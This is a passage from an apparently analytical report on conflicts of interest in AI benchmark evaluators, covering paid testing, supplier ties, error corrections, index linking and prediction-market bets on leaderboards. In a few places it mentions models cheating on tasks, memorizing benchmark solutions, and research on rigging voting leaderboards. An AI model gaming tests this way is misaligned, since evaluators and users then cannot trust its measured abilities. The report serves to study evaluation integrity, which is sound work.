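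Fees probably did play a part two years later. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank, some of it about the regulations that Doing Business measured. The draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second, but staff then changed Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead. The investigators concluded that one likely reason was to reward an important member and paying client, and they warned that such contracts could look like "a pay-to-play scheme".

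The same edition contains a close parallel to the complaint about Artificial Analysis and GPT-6 Astra. Staff had proposed a new way of scoring investor protection, to be introduced in a later edition after consultation. When Simeon Djankov, the official in charge, learned that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, he applied it within weeks instead. Djankov maintained that the new method was more accurate but admitted that he might have been wrong to introduce it without notice. Employees told the investigators that this broke the Bank's policy, but none of them could produce a written rule. The investigators could establish the motive because they had the Bank's emails and interviewed its staff. Nobody has published comparable evidence for or against the complaint about Artificial Analysis.

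In September 2021 the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report.

### What AI evaluators sell and who owns them

Arena sells private evaluations to developers. Sacra, a research site for investors, points out in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that these customers are the same laboratories Arena ranks in public, and that even the appearance of influence could damage the company. Arena's *Our response* argued that fresh votes quickly remove any bias from private testing. That answers the concern about lucky scores but not the concern about Arena earning income from the laboratories it ranks.

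Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December its sales were running at about $30 million a year. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in May 2025. A company with that valuation has to keep increasing its sales, and the developers with the largest budgets are its most obvious customers.

Design Arena, a voting leaderboard for visual design, has a similar business. According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, it offers developers a console for studying their models' performance, and its terms allow it to share users' content with those developers. It also publishes its configurations and randomises which models are compared. These controls make it harder to favour a customer in any single comparison, but they don't cover decisions about eligibility or display.

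Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its data and runs private tests for companies. It also tests models before release, as it did with GPT-5.6 for OpenAI. Such a test can give the developer an independent score to advertise on launch day, and it gives the evaluator something to publish before its competitors can. Both benefit even if no money changes hands, so a list of fees would not show this benefit.

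Some investors have stakes in both the companies that publish rankings and the AI developers they rank. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Arena's 2025 funding round, has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Lightspeed has invested in both Arena and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis received early funding from AI Grant, a programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both took jobs at Meta in 2025. None of this shows that an investor has influenced a ranking. But a large shareholder can help choose the managers who approve the rules, and readers can't take that into account if they don't know who the shareholders are.

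An employee can have a financial interest that the company does not share. Suppose a bet that pays $1 if a certain developer leads at the end of the month costs 40 cents. An employee who has already seen the deciding score can make a 60-cent profit on each bet. Shares are less tempting, because one benchmark result seldom moves the stock price of a company as large as Alphabet or Meta.

### Who supplies the tests and the judges

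Artificial Analysis sets the weights in the Intelligence Index, but other companies wrote several of the tests. Three of those companies, whose tests make up a quarter of the index, have close business ties to AI developers.

| Test | Weight | Supplier | Supplier's other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 15% | Cognition | Sells a coding assistant, trains its own coding models and buys access to other developers' models |
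| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Zapier | Sells business automation that can use many developers' models |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Surge AI | Sells training data to developers |

Cognition has the most direct conflict, because it competes with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools. It could choose tasks that suit its own models, even if it marked every answer fairly. Zapier's test uses programmed checks, which leave little room for biased marking, but Artificial Analysis uses a private part of Zapier's dataset. Zapier therefore presumably knows the questions, so keeping them from developers depends on both companies' discretion.

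Surge AI poses the danger that Bansal and Maini described for companies that both sell training data and rank models. It can have one group of experts write training examples for a developer and another write marking criteria for GDP.pdf, and both groups may have the same idea of a good answer. Surge's customers would then do better on the test without anyone cheating. Replacing Surge might not help, because the people best able to write difficult professional tasks often already work for companies that sell to developers.

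The evaluator's newer Cyber Index, which covers defence against hacking, gives outside companies a formal role. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it in September with four partners. Collinear AI and Vercel supplied private tests, while Nvidia and IBM advised on the index's scope and method. Both also develop their own language models. Their expertise is useful, but a developer that helps decide what a test measures has more influence than one that comments on a published proposal.

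The models used as judges are another source of conflicts of interest. On AA-Briefcase, each verdict comes from one judge on the panel of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Some tests outside the main index have only one judge. Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model to mark HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI created, and a Google model to judge Code2Video-AA, in which models produce videos from code.

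### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and kept most of the problems and answers private. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

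OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding, and Epoch's contract had prevented it from telling them until around the time of the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, acknowledged that Epoch should have insisted on being more open.

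In January 2025 Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but 50. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April, the model solved about 10%. That model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had also allowed more computing in its test, so the result isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But Epoch's late disclosure had given outsiders good reason to wonder whether it had.

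For FrontierMath Tier 4, a later and harder set of 50 problems, Epoch kept 20 problems and their solutions from OpenAI. Epoch can therefore compare an OpenAI model's results on problems the company could have seen with its results on the withheld ones. The comparison can detect only large differences. If a model solves about half of 28 shared problems and half of 20 withheld ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 29 percentage points.

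Epoch now discloses the arrangement, and readers should keep it in mind when they use Epoch to check other evaluators. For example, Epoch supplied the outside evidence that the Intelligence Index ranked OpenAI's Astra more accurately after its September changes.

### How evaluators answer the charge

Concern for reputation discourages evaluators from favouring customers, especially at a young company with competitors. Evaluators say that their business depends on their reputation, because nobody would pay for a test from a company known to sell places in its ranking. But S&P and Moody's depended on their reputations too, and Li and colleagues cite other research in which rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Reputation works best as a restraint when customers can detect favouritism, and a small change to a marking rule is very hard to detect.

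A second defence is that an evaluator with many customers risks losing the rest if it favours one. If ten developers each provide a tenth of its income, helping one annoys the other nine. This protects customers from favouritism towards one of them, but it doesn't protect a university laboratory or a small company that buys nothing. The paying developers may also want some of the same things, such as more private testing or less publicity for failures. In Doing Business, the staff chose changes that would do the least damage to other countries' results, so few other governments had a reason to object.

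Artificial Analysis says that no company can pay for a place in its public results. It also runs some tests through accounts that do not carry its name, so a developer cannot recognise the evaluator and give it a faster service or a better model than ordinary customers get. Anonymous testing protects well against cheating by developers, but not against favouritism by the evaluator. It also cannot work for tests before release, when the developer has to give the evaluator access.

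### What the remedies stop and what they cost

**Fee disclosure.** Li and colleagues could study ratings because databases record when each company bought one. They suspected that companies might also seek favour by buying consulting services from S&P, but had no records of those purchases. Private tests of AI models are mostly hidden too. If an evaluator published a yearly list of its customers, with each one's share of its income in broad bands, outsiders could check whether rule changes tended to favour the developers that paid. They would have to interpret the results carefully, because the richest developers can afford both the best models and the most private tests, so an honest switch to harder tests may favour paying customers as a group.

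A list would cost almost nothing to prepare, but publishing it too soon might reveal a coming launch. A delay of six months would usually prevent this. The list should include free services, early access, suppliers of tests and large investors. Disclosure does not stop an evaluator from favouring a customer, and FrontierMath shows that it has to come before the result that readers need to judge.

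**Separate teams.** Separating sales from ranking staff stops an account manager from asking for a better score, but not the chief executive, who is responsible for both sides. The pressure on the Doing Business staff came from the top of the Bank, and Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank consider keeping the rankings within the team until they were final. An evaluator can easily adopt the same rule, so that nobody outside the ranking team sees a model's score before the team has fixed the method and recorded the result. In a company of ten people the founders may do both jobs, so at least one named person without sales duties should make the final decision on scores. The drawback is that sales staff can no longer tell a developer in advance how its model did, a service that some customers may value.

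An employee who used to work for a developer, or whose partner works for one, can be recused from decisions that affect it. This is easy when few people have such ties, but it doesn't work for a conflict that everyone shares. If OpenAI provides a fifth of an evaluator's income, every employee's salary depends partly on OpenAI, and recusal would leave nobody to make the decision. A rule change also affects every developer, so an employee with a tie to one of them would have to stay out of all discussions of the ranking's weights. Recusal is more useful for disputes about a single model's result.

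An evaluator should forbid its staff and contractors to bet on AI rankings or trade individual shares in the companies it ranks. It can exempt broad investment funds, because a ranking barely affects their value. The ban should also cover people at test suppliers and developers who see results early, which requires a clause in their contracts. The ban mainly burdens employees who own shares from an earlier job and would have to sell them or recuse themselves. An evaluator can't easily detect bets placed through a friend or an anonymous account, but it can log who opened each unpublished score and when, which makes suspicions easier to investigate.

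**Mixed judge panels.** Suppose each judge raises its own developer's models' win rate in close contests by ten percentage points, a little less than the difference between the two judges in Bansal and Maini's simulation. If an OpenAI model were the only judge on AA-Briefcase, another OpenAI model would win 60% of its contests with an equally good opponent, giving it a lead of about 70 rating points, worth 0.5 points on the Intelligence Index. With three judges from different developers, each chosen equally often, it would win 53.3% against an opponent whose developer has no judge on the panel, for a lead of about 23 rating points, or 0.2 index points.

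The panel therefore removes two-thirds of the advantage at no extra cost, because each verdict still needs only one judge. Having all three judges vote would cost three times as much and, if their errors are independent, leave the OpenAI model winning 55% of the time. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all receive the same remaining bonus, so it cancels out when their models meet one another and still puts models from Meta, Moonshot AI and every other developer at a disadvantage.

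An evaluator could remove this bonus from head-to-head contests by never letting a judge decide a contest involving its own developer's model. At most two of the three judges would have a conflict, so one would always be available. When judges mark answers against fixed criteria, the same rule would make the marks less comparable, because different models could get different judges and some judges are stricter than others. Artificial Analysis gives each criterion to the same judge for every model, which keeps the marks comparable but leaves any favouritism in place. Adding a judge from a developer not already represented on the panel would reduce that favouritism further.

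Of these remedies, pooled funding has the strongest evidence, which comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

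Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant had met the pollution standard. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants in that group also reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't separate the effects of the pool, the repeated readings and the extra pay.

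An AI version could charge every developer the same published fee for each model it enters, with an exemption for small laboratories. An independent fund would pay the evaluators and have someone else rerun a random fifth of the results. Running Astra cost $3,013. At that price, rechecking a fifth of about 200 entries would cost about $120,000, and most models are cheaper to run. Getting developers to join would be harder. Gujarat could require plants to submit an audit, but no developer has to pay for a ranking, and those that do well under the present system have little reason to change it.

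Governments could provide the money instead, but many want their own countries' developers to do well. South Korea's science ministry has already asked Stanford to recheck its count of notable Korean models, and Doing Business was published by an institution owned by the governments it ranked. A public grant would be safer if it ran for several years and the government could not withdraw it over a result. Until someone sets up a larger pool, an evaluator could test the idea by letting a foundation pay for random rechecks and choose which results to repeat.

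## Correcting errors and linking old scores to new ones

Random rechecks will eventually find a wrong score, and the evaluator then has to decide what to do about the scores it has already published. A correction replaces a score that was wrong under the evaluator's own rules, for example because a marking program crashed. A revision introduces a new rule, but the old score remains correct under the old rule. Restatement means recalculating and republishing earlier scores for either reason.

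Suppose OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra's 61 points on September 3, 2026. Six days later the Artificial Analysis site showed 53 because the evaluator had changed the tests. The advertisement would still have been true, but it would have looked inflated. Adding "version 4.1.1" to the score would have cleared up the confusion. If the 61 had come from a marking error instead, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it, and any competitor that had lost a comparison because of the error could fairly have complained.

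An evaluator can be tempted to hide a mistake by labeling its correction a revision, or to apply a new rule at once by presenting it as an urgent correction.

Corrections and rule revisions are hard to tell apart when a language model does the marking. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the grading models for three tests with one it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. Whether this was a revision or a correction depends on the original rule. It was a revision if an answer counted whenever GPT-4o, a previous grader, accepted it, but a correction if an answer had to match the official one, since GPT-4o's misreadings were then errors. An evaluator can settle this in advance by stating what its grader is supposed to detect.

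The same patch corrected an error in the bank-support test τ³-Banking. The test's grader had wrongly marked some attempts in which a model ran into trouble and then recovered, and Sierra, which makes the test, had fixed it. Artificial Analysis reported only the patch's combined effect and replaced all its published scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the largest gain, 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, came from the correction.

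### How an index provider handles errors

S&P Dow Jones Indices' written error policy allows it to recalculate a share index after a wrong closing price, a missed or misapplied corporate event such as a share split, or a mistake in calculation or data entry. If it discovers the error within two trading days, the index manager can order the recalculation. After that, the index committee decides, taking into account how much a recalculation would disrupt the market. The committee also decides whether to recalculate when S&P has misapplied its own method and included the wrong companies or weights.

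S&P therefore doesn't promise to correct every error. FTSE Russell similarly recalculates only for errors it considers significant, and it promises in its index rules to notify users when it does.

Index providers have good reason to leave some old errors alone, because funds have already traded on the published weights. Revising the index's history can't undo those trades, and it would make a fund that had followed the index faithfully appear to have deviated from it. AI evaluators rarely have this problem, so they can correct a score that is a year old. They could still divide authority as S&P does, letting the ranking team fix a recent mistake but requiring someone else's approval to change an older score.

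### Corrections to AI tests

In SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Artificial Analysis used to fail any program that ran for more than 60 seconds, even if the code was correct. In September 2026, it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test. SciCode made up 10% of the index, so a model that had wrongly failed 3% of the test would have gained 0.3 points from the fix alone. But Artificial Analysis released the fix in version 4.2, together with two new tests and new weights, so it is impossible to separate the fix's effect on the index from the effects of the other changes.

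Epoch AI audited its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the ranking stayed broadly similar. OpenAI's December 2024 result of about 25% for its o3 model can't be compared directly with a newer model's score on the corrected problems, because some of the difference would come from the corrections.

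The October 2026 update of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, combined corrections with other changes. Artificial Analysis fixed ambiguous and faulty questions, but it also dropped easy ones, removed 600 that it had published and added new ones, which cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It reported that models scored 2 points lower on average on the test's own scale, but the median drop was only 0.6, so some models must have fallen much further. Those models may have learned the published questions or benefited from the faulty ones. Rescoring the old answers with only the faulty questions fixed would have helped to separate the two explanations.

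In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the physics test CritPt v2 after the test's creators made the marking more robust. Regrading all the models together is right, because correcting only the model whose developer complained would favour that developer. Artificial Analysis didn't record in its version history how far any score moved. It keeps its results on the original CritPt on a separate page, so readers can still check old claims about that test.

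An evaluator that has stored a model's answers can regrade them even after the developer withdraws the model, but it can't run a new test without access to the model.

Complaints from developers can also bias corrections. Suppose a marking program wrongly fails ten of a model's 100 answers and wrongly passes another ten. The developer checks the failures and reports the ten errors there, but has no reason to look for wrongful passes. Fixing only the reported errors raises the score by ten points, although the original total was right. Large developers can check more failures than small laboratories. After confirming a complaint, the evaluator should therefore also re-mark a random sample of passes for every model.

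### METR's revisions

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs to finish tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In early 2026, METR revised these estimates and then corrected them.

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors, so the revision also included some corrections.

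| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new estimates lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made progress look faster. The doubling time from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. For its longest trend, it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time for that trend stayed at 196 days, so a reader who saw only the joined series would have missed the change.

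The correction followed on March 3. METR fits a curve that gives each model's chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's code contained a penalty that pushed β towards zero and made the curves too flat. Suppose a model's curve shows an 80% chance of success on two-hour tasks. The chance falls to 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, but at 11.3 hours if β is 0.8, so the flatter curve makes the model look more capable.

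METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Some defensible choices would have moved the estimate more than the mistake did. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A change is a correction if it fixes a mistake, whatever its size. METR therefore had to fix the penalty but could keep the public tasks, since including them was a reasonable decision.

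METR's records are better than most. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction by date, keeps both the old and new estimates, and links to the data and code. The entry doesn't give the size of the correction, but the longer explanation of March 20 does.

### Retiring a flawed coding benchmark

Some benchmarks have too many faults to be worth repairing. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that it had helped to select. It had re-examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass even an unfair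 test, so higher scores among the top models may reflect more memorization.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark and, like other developers, has an interest in which tests stay in use. Outsiders can check its detailed findings, so those are more useful than the announcement.

Artificial Analysis removed SciCode from its index in October, less than eight weeks after announcing the repaired time limit. It gave no reason in its version history. The reason matters because the old results are still valid if the test had become too easy, but people should stop quoting them if the evaluator had found more faults.

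### Joining two versions of an index

Linking joins scores from an old and a new version of an index into one continuous series. Without it, top scores can fall even as models improve. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the Intelligence Index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 in the summer of 2026, although the best models had clearly improved.

The simplest method uses one model that has scores under both versions:

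link factor = new score / old score

Dividing any new score by this factor converts it to the old scale. For the change from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3, the result depends heavily on which model the factor comes from. The last column shows the converted score of a later model that gets 52 points under version 4.3.

| Linking model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Link factor | 52 points on the old scale |
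|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 0.87 | 59.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 0.80 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 0.77 | 67.5 |

The highest of these old scores was Fable 5.1's 66. The later model beats that score if Sol is the link, but falls six points short if Astra is. Rounding in the published scores changes each factor by less than 0.02, so it can't explain the gap between Astra's factor and Sol's.

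Averaging the conversion factors from several models is safer than relying on one. The geometric mean of the three factors is about 0.81, which converts 52 points under the new rules to 64 under the old ones. But the average is still wrong for models used to calculate it. It converts Astra's 53 to 65 and Sol's 47 to 58, though both scored 61 under the old rules. No single factor can fit both models, because they had the same old score and now differ by six points.

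The next revision was even harder to link. Between versions 4.3 and 5, Astra rose from 53 to 57, a factor of 1.08, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32, a factor of 0.73. Linking scores across several versions means multiplying these factors together, so an unusual linking model at one step distorts every later score. Using ratios also assumes that zero means the same under both versions, which is doubtful when the new tests are much harder.

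### Scales designed for changing tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids single link factors by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models at the same time. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

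expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose a model with a capability of 150 takes two tests with slopes of 0.1. It scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, so the old test has a difficulty of 140 and the new one 160. A newer model that scores 50% on the new test then gets a capability of 160, even if it never took the old one. The lower scores on the new test are attributed to its difficulty, so they don't make the models look worse. In practice, Epoch estimates all the values together and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

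The formula fixes only relative positions, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This can move other scores. Suppose the raw estimates are 1.0 for Sonnet, 3.0 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for a newer model. The newer model's index score is

130 + 20 × (4.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 165

If new data lower GPT-5's raw estimate to 2.9, the newer model's score rises to 166.8, although its own raw estimate hasn't changed. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly in this way and that it may revisit the two fixed points, so a quoted score needs a date. Datamager built an index whose published scores never change. This is convenient for anyone who has quoted one, but it also preserves early mistakes.

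Epoch's approach makes several assumptions:

- **One general ability explains most results.** If this were exactly true, two models that were level on one set of tests would stay roughly level on another. Astra and Sol did not. The formula treats such differences as noise, although they may be real strengths and weaknesses.
- **A test's difficulty stays the same.** If developers train on a benchmark, it becomes easier for later models, and the index mistakes some of that for greater capability.
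- **Enough models have taken both old and new tests.** Without this overlap, the data can't show how much harder the new tests are.
- **The scores are a fair sample.** Epoch uses some results that developers reported themselves, and adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting.

The method also changes. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a switch that gives the index better-founded margins of uncertainty. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, which is a possible conflict of interest. Epoch says the index is its own independent product.

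Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Its *AI Trends* page describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own tests. The index presumably relies on the same broad assumptions as Epoch's. Because Artificial Analysis uses its own results, it can apply more consistent settings than Epoch can, but one company's choice of tests then shapes the whole scale. Outsiders can reproduce Epoch's index from its public code, but they can't reproduce the Progress Index from the *AI Trends* page, which gives no formula, fixed points or minimum number of tests.

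Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, switched from the Intelligence Index to Epoch's index in November 2026. Only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so it could no longer show the AI race since 2023.

A linked scale can rank models correctly and still misstate how far apart they are. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training left the ranking almost identical (an agreement of 0.998 out of 1) but changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original figure. Evaluators often defend a change by reporting that the order stayed the same. That may be enough for a buyer who wants the best model, but not for someone measuring the pace of progress.

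### What to keep public

Every published score needs a version number that changes with any revision that could affect the score, even a small fix. The version number, the model's effort setting and the date should appear next to the score and in any chart that developers can copy. An index like Epoch's, which recalculates everything as data arrive, can use dated snapshots instead.

The evaluator should keep the old tables on its own site. Datamager had to recover earlier versions of the Intelligence Index from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages but may miss a version that lasted only a few days. After a correction, the evaluator should add a clear warning to the old table and show the corrected score beside each wrong one.

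Overlap scores are the results of the same models under both the old and new versions. They should cover weak and middling models as well as the leaders, and models from several developers, because the link factors differ so much. The evaluator has to collect them while the old models are still available. It should also publish the results for each test so readers can choose their own linking method.

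Each change also needs a label and a reason. For SciCode, a useful entry would have labeled the change a correction and explained that the 60-second limit had caused correct programs to fail. It would also have included when the fault began, who found it, and every model's score before and after the repair, separately from the effects of the new tests in version 4.2. When one release contains both corrections and revisions, the evaluator can publish an intermediate set of scores with only the errors fixed. A developer could then see whether its old advertisement needs a new version label or has to come down.

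## Writing a ranking into a contract, a purchase or a bet

After a ranking's rules change, a developer can add a version number to an old advertisement, but someone who has bet on the ranking or signed a contract that depends on it usually can't rewrite the terms. Prediction markets are the best place to see how these agreements work, because their operators publish the terms and pay out on a fixed day.

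### Bets on Arena's leaderboard

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Kalshi and Polymarket both run monthly markets on who will lead Arena's text leaderboard. The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. Polymarket's volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million in October 2026.

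The money at risk was probably much smaller than the trading volume, because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands and may count a one-cent contract as a full dollar. For June 2026, DeFi Rate lists $22.3 million in volume, while Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* lists $5 million and 7,380 traders. Of the $4.7 million total in the October 2025 market, $1.1 million was in contracts on Microsoft, which lost, and $417,000 was in contracts on Google, which won, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*

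The table compares the two platforms' terms for December 2026, using DeFi Rate's summary and the general terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the bettor picks | A model | A company |
| Leaderboard | Text, style control off | Text, style control off |
| Time of check (Eastern) | 10 a.m., December 31 | Noon, December 31 |
| Column | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Ties | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
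| If Arena's site is down | Kalshi decides the payouts | Polymarket waits; if the site never returns, "Other" wins |

Both platforms settle bets on Arena's ranking with style control off, but Arena's default ranking adjusts for answer style, so a bettor who just opens the site may see a different order from the one that decides the bet. Polymarket ran a parallel market for June 2026 with style control on, but Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* lists only 1,747 traders for it. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the terms of a similar market for December 2025, which specified the "default (style control on)". If Arena had changed its default before the ranking was checked, "default" and "style control on" would have contradicted each other.

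Kalshi's contracts cover only the models it lists. In July, September and October 2026, none of those models finished first, so someone who had bought every contract would have lost everything they bet. Arena can also list one model several times, at different effort settings. The winning Kalshi contract in August was for Claude Opus 5 at its max setting, and a contract on the high setting would have lost.

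Kalshi offers a similar bet on LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite its questions. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) that the fifth-placed coding model in August 2026 came from Abacus.AI, for which Kalshi had no contract. All nine contracts pay zero if an unlisted company wins, an outcome to which a panel of eight forecasters gave a 9.5% chance.

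### One set of votes, different winners

Suppose Google's best model has an unrounded score of 1503.4 and Anthropic's has 1502.6, each with a margin of error of five points. The site shows 1503 for both. With style control on, Anthropic's model leads by seven points. The result depends on which of four wordings the platform chose.

| Terms | Winner |
|---|---|
| Displayed score, then alphabetical order | Anthropic |
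| Rank, then unrounded score | Google |
| Rank (UB), with no payment for a tie | Nobody |
| Highest score with style control on | Anthropic |

All four rules resemble terms that platforms have used. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17* uses the score column and breaks ties alphabetically, though its terms don't specify whether hidden decimals can break a tie. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*, three weeks later, uses rank and then unrounded scores. Polymarket Explorer's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut* counts only the displayed score, so 1509.6 would meet its 1510 threshold if the site rounded it up.

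The "no payment" rule comes from an older bet, Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*. Rank (UB), where "UB" means upper bound, was Arena's old shared rank and now appears only as the better end of the rank spread. Under the older terms, Google's contract would lose if Kalshi used the spread and win if Kalshi used the new rank column.

Kalshi's current tie-break removes most of this risk. The model with the highest score always has a best possible rank of 1, because no other model can be clearly better. If other models share that rank, the tie-break picks the one with the highest score. The contract therefore resolves to the same model under either reading, unless the top scores are equal after rounding.

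The outcome of a bet can also depend on the hour when the ranking is checked. Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon to its text leaderboard on September 30, 2026, the day of that month's check. Anthropic won the September bet on Polymarket, and Google won the October one. Arena's changelog doesn't list times, so it is unclear whether Argon was added after the noon check or was already listed but ranked behind Anthropic's model.

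Polymarket's December terms exclude models marked AutoEval, while Kalshi's general terms have no such exclusion. AutoEval, one of Arena's newer methods, uses a program trained to predict human votes to score a new model before enough people have voted. Arena reports that the program picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded ten points.

Neither platform's published terms for these markets cover other changes to Arena's method before the check. On May 12, 2026, Arena began counting a new kind of vote and planned to add older votes of that kind over the following month. Bettors in the May and June markets had to accept any resulting change in scores.

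### Disputes, manipulation and inside information

Kalshi ignores revisions that Arena makes after a contract expires. This lets it pay promptly, but it also means that a false ranking can decide the payout if it is corrected only after the contract expires. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a similar case in music. In June 2026 a song reached first place on Spotify's American chart, and Kalshi paid the people who had bet on it. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

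Arena has a similar weakness in principle. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the rankings in a simulated version of the leaderboard without defenses, and its researchers worked with Arena on protections. There is no public proof that anyone has rigged Arena to win a bet.

The known insider cases concern AI news other than rankings. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune. The terms in Robinhood's *Top AI this week* bar the evaluator's employees and anyone with important unpublished information from trading. That should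 also cover a developer's employee who has seen a private Arena score.

Holders of a digital token called UMA can vote on disputed Polymarket results, and some of them may have money on the outcome. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that one prominent voter admitted to regularly voting on contracts he held. Kalshi decides unclear cases itself. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a dispute unrelated to AI in which Kalshi settled a contract at the last traded prices, 74 cents for "No" and 26 cents for "Yes", and a trader complained to the federal regulator.

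### What averaging did for Bitcoin bets

The best evidence that settlement terms affect manipulation comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays if Bitcoin's price rises over five minutes. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last seconds to push the price across its starting level.

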